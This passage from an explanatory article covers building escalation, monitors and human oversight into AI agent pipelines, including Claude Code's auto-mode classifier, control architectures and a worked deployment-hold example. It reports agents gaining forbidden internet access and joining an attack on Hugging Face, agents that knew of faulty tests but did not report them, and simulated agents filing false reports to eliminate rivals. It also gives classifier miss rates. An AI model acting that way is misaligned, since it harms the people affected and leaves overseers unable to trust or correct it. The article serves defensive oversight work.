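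OpenAI's staff also had a reporting problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That makes pausing the default, whereas on the agents' board silence had meant permission to proceed.

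### Agents that know and do not report

In Gomez's experiment, monitoring showed that the agent's reasoning accurately described the fault in 275 of the runs with the reporting tool. The agent filed an accurate report in only 80 of those runs. In the other 195, or 71 percent, it had apparently identified the fault but did not use the tool to report it.

Not all of these are failures. Some agents may have mentioned the fault in their submitted answer, and others may have solved the problem properly and seen no reason to report it. The prompt presented the tool mainly as something for agents that were stuck or facing a conflict. A developer who wants agents to report every faulty test, including those they have found a way around, would have to ask for that.

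Better detection would not have helped in those 195 runs, and more encouragement to notice problems would probably not have helped at Hugging Face, where agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it. The agents there did not seem afraid of anyone. They treated reporting as somebody else's job, or as something they had no means to do. A clear duty to report and a working channel address those two reasons. Gomez's results suggest that the combination helps most models, though one model had both and never filed a report.

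For a model like that, the developer can look for the problem in the agent's reasoning without waiting for a report. OpenAI had monitors that do this but was not running them on the evaluations in question. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI based that estimate on a test it ran after the fact, when it knew what to look for, and this kind of monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they know.

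Neither experiment tested whether an agent would use a channel to a human to report another agent or its own earlier cheating. Reporting a faulty test does not harm another agent, and the agent that reports it gives up little. A useful next experiment would give agents a reporting tool and a shared message board where some of their peers are already cheating, then vary whether the prompt requires them to report the cheating.

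## Building escalation into an AI pipeline

In Gomez's experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a reporting tool and a written duty to use it, but never filed a report. Developers can avoid relying on the agent's choice by building escalation into the software around it. To deploy a program or send a payment, a language model must write a request, known as a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. That software can hold the request and refer it to someone first, whatever the agent has decided.

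### Suspending and resuming an agent

This kind of escalation has six steps:

1. A control program intercepts the tool call before it takes effect.
2. It suspends the agent and saves its state, so that the work can continue from the same point.
3. It registers a pending decision, with the evidence and a deadline.
4. It notifies a named person or agent who has the authority to decide.
5. It applies the answer or, if the deadline passes, the default.
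6. It resumes the agent or stops it, and records what happened.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an operation called "escalate". The control program sends the agent's current state and the context to a named authority, which can be a person, an agent with more authority or an outside approval process. The agent then waits for a response.

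The authority can respond with any of six interruptions, rather than just yes or no. The table shows each one for an agent about to raise a product's price and email customers about it.

| Interruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | Wait while a program checks the new price |
| Escalate | Ask the head of sales |
| Narrow | Continue, but without access to the list of overseas customers |
| Modify | Correct the price in the email, then send it |
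| Defer | Send the email only once the legal review is on file |
| Rollback | Restore the old price and send a correction |

The control program has to act before the tool call takes effect outside the system, a moment Tallam calls the action commit. Until then it can block the call, but afterwards someone has to undo the effects, which is not always possible.

Tallam's "escalate" has no time limit, although "pause" and "defer" can have one. If the person who must reply, such as the head of sales, is on holiday, the agent could wait forever. If nobody responds before a pause runs out, the agent resumes and carries on unless a later check stops it. A developer who uses this design should add a deadline to "escalate" and choose what the agent does by default when time runs out by comparing the harm from stopping with the harm from going ahead. The design is stricter about technical faults,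 and the action does not proceed if a component that must enforce a decision fails.

It also limits what agents can delegate. An agent has only the powers that every person and agent above it in the chain also has. If a manager may deploy software and change databases but lets the orchestrator only deploy software, no agent working for the orchestrator can change a database. This limits the damage a compromised agent can do. But a monitor started by the orchestrator would have only the powers the orchestrator gives it, so a person or the platform should give the monitor the power to pause the orchestrator's deployments.

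Tallam tested the core of the control program in isolation, and it made each decision in a few microseconds. The test did not cover the wait for a person, which is the larger delay in an escalation. Tallam argues for the design's safety properties but does not formally prove them, and leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

Suspending the agent at every tool call would halt its work, so the developer also needs a rule for which calls to intercept. Roitman suggests considering whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs and whether it is new in this context. A program can often check the first two from the tool call itself. The agent's confidence is less reliable, since models often misjudge their own accuracy.

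### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that reviews some of Claude Code's actions. Claude Code can read files and edit those within the project without review. Other actions, such as most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If the verdict is "block", the second stage reasons about the same information at length and makes the final decision.

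When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and returns the decision to the human. If there is no human to ask, the run ends.

This escalation ladder starts by holding the action, without challenging it first, which makes sense when a command takes effect in a second. The objection goes to the agent first, so a person doesn't have to deal with every block. But the limit counts all blocks equally, so an attempt to wipe a production database counts the same as an attempt to upload a harmless script. For actions that a person must always approve, the user can write an "ask" rule, which prompts for approval even in auto mode.

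Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless calls, but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

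If needless blocks were independent, the chance of blocking three given harmless calls in a row would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. In practice they cluster. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, such as the fact that a server belongs to the company. A third block in a row therefore suggests that either the agent is persisting with something dangerous or the classifier is missing a fact, and a person can help in both cases.

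In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Better detection of danger would not correct this misjudgement of what the user had authorised.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Withholding this text protects it from the kind of deference that changed the auditor's verdict in the clinical pipeline. When Anthropic included the text, the classifier did worse on the unauthorised actions. But without it, the classifier may lack a fact that would have justified the action.

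Chains of agents need another check. A subagent receives its task from an orchestrator as a user message, so a classifier watching only the subagent would treat every task as authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews a task before the orchestrator hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions once the subagent finishes. The first review can block the handoff, but the second can only attach a warning.

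When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, in most sessions the user sees only the words "Blocked by classifier", with no evidence for the decision. When the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action but leaves it out of the list of recent denials, so a developer who counted failures from that list alone would miss those cases.

Anthropic also distinguishes instructions in conversation from rules in the settings. The classifier will enforce an instruction such as "don't push until I review", but that instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. An "ask" or "deny" rule in the settings stays in force.

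### The comparison with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's own study of whether the classifier does better than people. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary approval request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the command did not run even if they approved it.

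Testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A tester reviewing the 116 commands that the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more, or about 5 percent. That is lower than the testers' overall rate, so people were especially likely to miss the commands that the classifier missed. Routine human approval after the classifier would therefore have added little in this test.

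Testers also did worse as they answered more requests. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is some of the evidence on reviewer fatigue that Turan called for. But testers who approve everything quickly may reach 50 requests sooner, which would make the decline look steeper than it is.

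The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to all human review. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a deleted file. Each saw only one dangerous command, in text that had replaced an ordinary request. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either side would have blocked useful work. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

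Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks written to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

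Claude Code users review plans more critically than single actions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them but 3 percent of requests to approve single actions. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or priorities more than safety. Still, when human attention is limited, a developer might get more from it by asking people to approve a plan than by asking them to approve each command that follows.

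Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode cannot approve some actions, including deletions of critical folders, which no mode approves automatically. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

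*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each command when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had earlier built a tool that approved about 90 percent of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. That design escalates sooner than auto mode, but a single reviewer would have about 50 requests to answer for every 500 actions.

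The classifier blocked at least one action in roughly 10 percent of Gusto's sessions, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that it is useful. False alarms could also explain the figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one needless block. Gusto would need to check whether the blocks were justified.

### When an agent may interrupt an operator

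*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes rules for a shared "workroom" in which several agents support the staff of a nuclear control room. A coding agent can usually wait for someone to read its message, but a nuclear plant keeps running in the meantime, and its operators may be dealing with an alarm when an agent tries to alert them.

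Each agent has rules for when to speak and when to stay silent. The alarm monitor speaks when an alarm appears or changes priority, and gives the time and source of its reading. It does not suggest a cause unless asked. Another agent challenges unsupported claims and old readings, but should keep its objections short and drop them once someone has settled the matter.

When an agent is asked to consider speaking and has nothing to add, it sends a "pass" message with a reason, such as "outside my role" or "not enough evidence". The software logs these messages without interrupting anyone, so an operator can distinguish an agent that checked and found nothing from one that crashed. Without that record, people may mistake an agent's silence for agreement.

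When order matters, messages normally go to a named recipient, because several agents may answer at once if they all receive every message. The operator can pause the whole room, ask what has changed or what the agents disagree about, and then choose who speaks next. In Hildebrandt's example, the agents can read plant data but not control the plant, so their last step is to tell the human staff, who issue all commands.

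An agent's warning can be out of date by the time it arrives, because the agent doesn't see what happens while it writes. The software should attach a time to every reading, and cancel or recheck the warning if conditions have changed since then. Otherwise a plant operator who has just closed a valve may have to deal with a warning that it is open.

Hildebrandt argues for this design using research on conversation and teamwork but does not test it. He also does not say how serious a concern must be to justify interrupting a busy operator. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) offers some evidence on that question. It studied people supervising a robot as it explored an area, and compared a fixed alert threshold, no alerts, and a policy trained in simulation to alert the operator when help was likely to be useful.

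With the trained policy, the robot explored the most area. Operators received fewer alerts than with the fixed threshold and reported a lower workload than in either of the other conditions. The comparison with no alerts suggests that removing alerts doesn't reduce workload when the operator has to keep looking for problems. These alerts were requests for help, so the study doesn't show how people respond when a machine challenges their decision. But a monitor could apply the same idea by interrupting sooner when the operator can still change the outcome.

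### False reports and how to limit them

The agents discussed so far had nothing to gain from raising a false concern. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that could benefit from false reports. Marketing agents competed for votes on social media, chatbots competed for users, and fishing companies shared a lake. The agents had rules to follow and could report each other for breaking them. At first, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation.

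Half the agents in each run were "bad". The researchers had either trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings, or prompted them to win at all costs. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the trained bad agents filed many false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told any bad agent to misuse the reports. Good agents in those settings disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

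In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. A marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, but a fishing company gains most by removing those that overfish. This suggests that the agents' incentives affected whether they told the truth.

Ye and Steinhardt tested four remedies:

- **Checked:** a small model checks each report before anyone is removed.
- **Backfire:** the same check, but a failed report removes the agent that made it.
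- **RepVote:** each agent has a reliability score based on its past reports. A check takes place only when the scores of those accusing an agent add up to a set level.
- **EscRepVote:** the same as RepVote, but each new false report counts more heavily against the sender than the one before.

The table shows how well each system separated bad agents from good ones when the bad agents had received the unrelated training. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

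| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did very well against agents prompted to abuse the system. It did worse than chance with the trained chatbots, because it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. It never removes an agent for a false report, so it fits better with the duty not to penalise a challenger.

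The arithmetic shows how the two scores differ. If an agent has made v correct reports and f false ones, its RepVote score is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Two false reports lower it to 2/5, and four correct ones bring it back to 2/3. In EscRepVote with a penalty factor of 3, the first false report counts as 3 and the second as 6, so the score falls to 2/12 and the agent needs 18 correct reports to return to 2/3.

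That severity is a problem in a safety system, because a monitor that has been wrong twice may be the only one to notice a real disaster. A developer could use the score to decide who checks a report and how soon, but should still have somebody check every report of serious, irreversible harm.

These simulations are harsher than most company pipelines, where one owner controls the agents and fewer than half of them are bad. Ye and Steinhardt treat each agent as either good or bad, and they do not test attacks on the model that checks the reports. Similar incentives could still arise inside a company if the developer keeps only the agents with the best results.

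The platform should attach the sender's identity to each report, because an agent could otherwise write another agent's name in the message and ruin that other agent's score. Someone other than the sender should check the evidence before anyone imposes a lasting penalty. Several matching reports may not be independent evidence, since a few bad agents in the simulations tried to recruit others to report a competitor.

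The channel also needs to limit the number of reports, because each one takes time to check. The software can merge reports about the same action and limit how many holds one agent can cause. Once an agent reaches its limit, a second monitor could review its next objection so that a true warning isn't discarded.

### A worked example

Suppose an orchestrator manages software releases for an online shop. A product manager has ordered it to deploy a new checkout program at 16:00. The release deletes a database column of discount codes that the refund program still reads. The following pseudocode runs in a separate control program. Only that program has the production credentials, so the orchestrator can only request a deployment.

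```
before deployment D reaches production:
    suspend D and save its state
    open a log with the verified identity of the sender

    facts = run fixed checks on D       # a failed check is a problem
    view  = monitor reviews D and facts # the monitor cannot deploy
    log facts and view

    if only the monitor objects, and it has caused 3 holds today:
        view = a second monitor reviews D and facts
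        log view
    if facts and view show no problem:
        resume D and finish

    for label in ("Concern", "Challenge"):
        send orchestrator: label, evidence, safer option, deadline
        reply = wait up to 2 minutes
        log label and reply
        if reply withdraws D:
            cancel D and finish
        if reply cites a new record:
            run the checks and the review again, with that record
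            log the results
            if they show no problem:
                resume D and finish

    for person in on-call list, except anyone who ordered D:
        send person the log and a deadline
        answer = wait up to 10 minutes
        log answer
        if answer is "cancel":
            cancel D and finish
        if answer is "release" or "change":
            apply any change and run the checks again
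            log the results
            if they show nothing new to worry about:
                resume D and finish

    cancel D, log "no decision", and tell whoever ordered it
```

One of the fixed checks compares the columns a release deletes with those that other programs have read in the past day. This is the measured trigger, and it works even if the monitor has no objection. The monitor can object to anything else, such as a refund page that tells customers something false. The log for this deployment might read:

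| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:00:00 | Orchestrator requests deployment; control program suspends it |
| 16:00:08 | Check fails: the refund program read the discount column 912 times in the past hour |
| 16:00:10 | Concern sent to orchestrator |
| 16:01:05 | Orchestrator replies that all tests passed |
| 16:01:06 | Challenge sent to orchestrator |
| 16:03:06 | No reply; control program contacts the on-call engineer |
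| 16:09:40 | Engineer keeps the column in the release and approves the rest |
| 16:12:10 | Checks pass; deployment resumes |

The orchestrator's reply about the tests cites no record that bears on the column, so it does not reopen the review. If it had cited a change made five minutes earlier that stopped the refund program from using the column, the control program would have rerun the checks. The monitor reviews the cited record, not the orchestrator's argument for going ahead, so it has less opportunity to defer to the orchestrator.

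The product manager can explain why she wants the release, but she cannot lift the hold, because she gave the order. The engineer on call did not give the order and has the authority to change the release. If the product manager were on call that day, the program would skip her and contact the next person.

With three people on the list, the hold lasts at most 34 minutes (two challenges of 2 minutes each and three waits of 10), plus the time for the checks. Cancelling is a sensible default for an ordinary release, which the team can deploy the next morning, but it would be a poor one for a repair that stops an attack in progress. For emergencies, the team could contact everyone on the list at once and prepare a smaller protective action, such as switching off the affected page. A person should decide what counts as an emergency, since an orchestrator trying to avoid delay might apply the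 label too freely.

The program runs the checks again before resuming the deployment because someone may have changed the database during the hold. If the checks find a new problem, the engineer's approval no longer covers the release, and the program contacts the next person.

### What to measure

The log provides most of what the team needs to judge the procedure, but not the harmful deployments that nobody challenged.

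| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Harmful deployments that nobody challenged, divided by all harmful deployments |
| False escalations | Unfounded challenges, divided by all challenges |
| Response time | Time from notification to decision, and the share of decisions made before the deadline |
| Overrides | Challenges that a person overruled, counted separately for justified and unfounded ones |

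Suppose the system handles 2,000 deployments in a month and challenges 60 of them. Only 15 of the challenges are justified, so three-quarters are false alarms. To estimate how many harmful deployments the system missed, the team reviews 200 of the 1,940 unchallenged ones and finds one that was harmful. That suggests about 10 misses in the month, but with a single case in the sample, the true number could be from one to about 50.

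Planted faults give a steadier measure of the miss rate. If the team sends 50 faulty releases through a copy of the system that cannot reach production, and the copy challenges 45, the miss rate is 10 percent. The test covers only the kinds of fault the team thought to plant, so the team should also review real incidents and ask whether any person or agent had noticed the problem beforehand.

Overrides are easy to misread. Suppose people decided all 60 challenges and overruled 40 of them. If 38 of those 40 were unfounded and two were justified, the people were mostly right. The team should then work on reducing false alarms and review each of the two justified challenges separately. It should also check whether the orchestrator withdrew any sound releases.

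An average response time can hide the cases that matter most. Ninety decisions that take 3 minutes and ten that take 40 average less than 7 minutes, but those ten would all miss the 10-minute deadline. Hildebrandt would also test how quickly a returning operator can work out the current state, the open disagreements and the decisions still needed. An engineer who answers within a minute but needs ten more to understand the case will still miss the deadline.

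Because reviewers can tire, the team should also record how many challenges each reviewer had already handled that day. If reviewers overrule a larger share of justified challenges late in a shift, the team can add a second reviewer or reduce false alarms.
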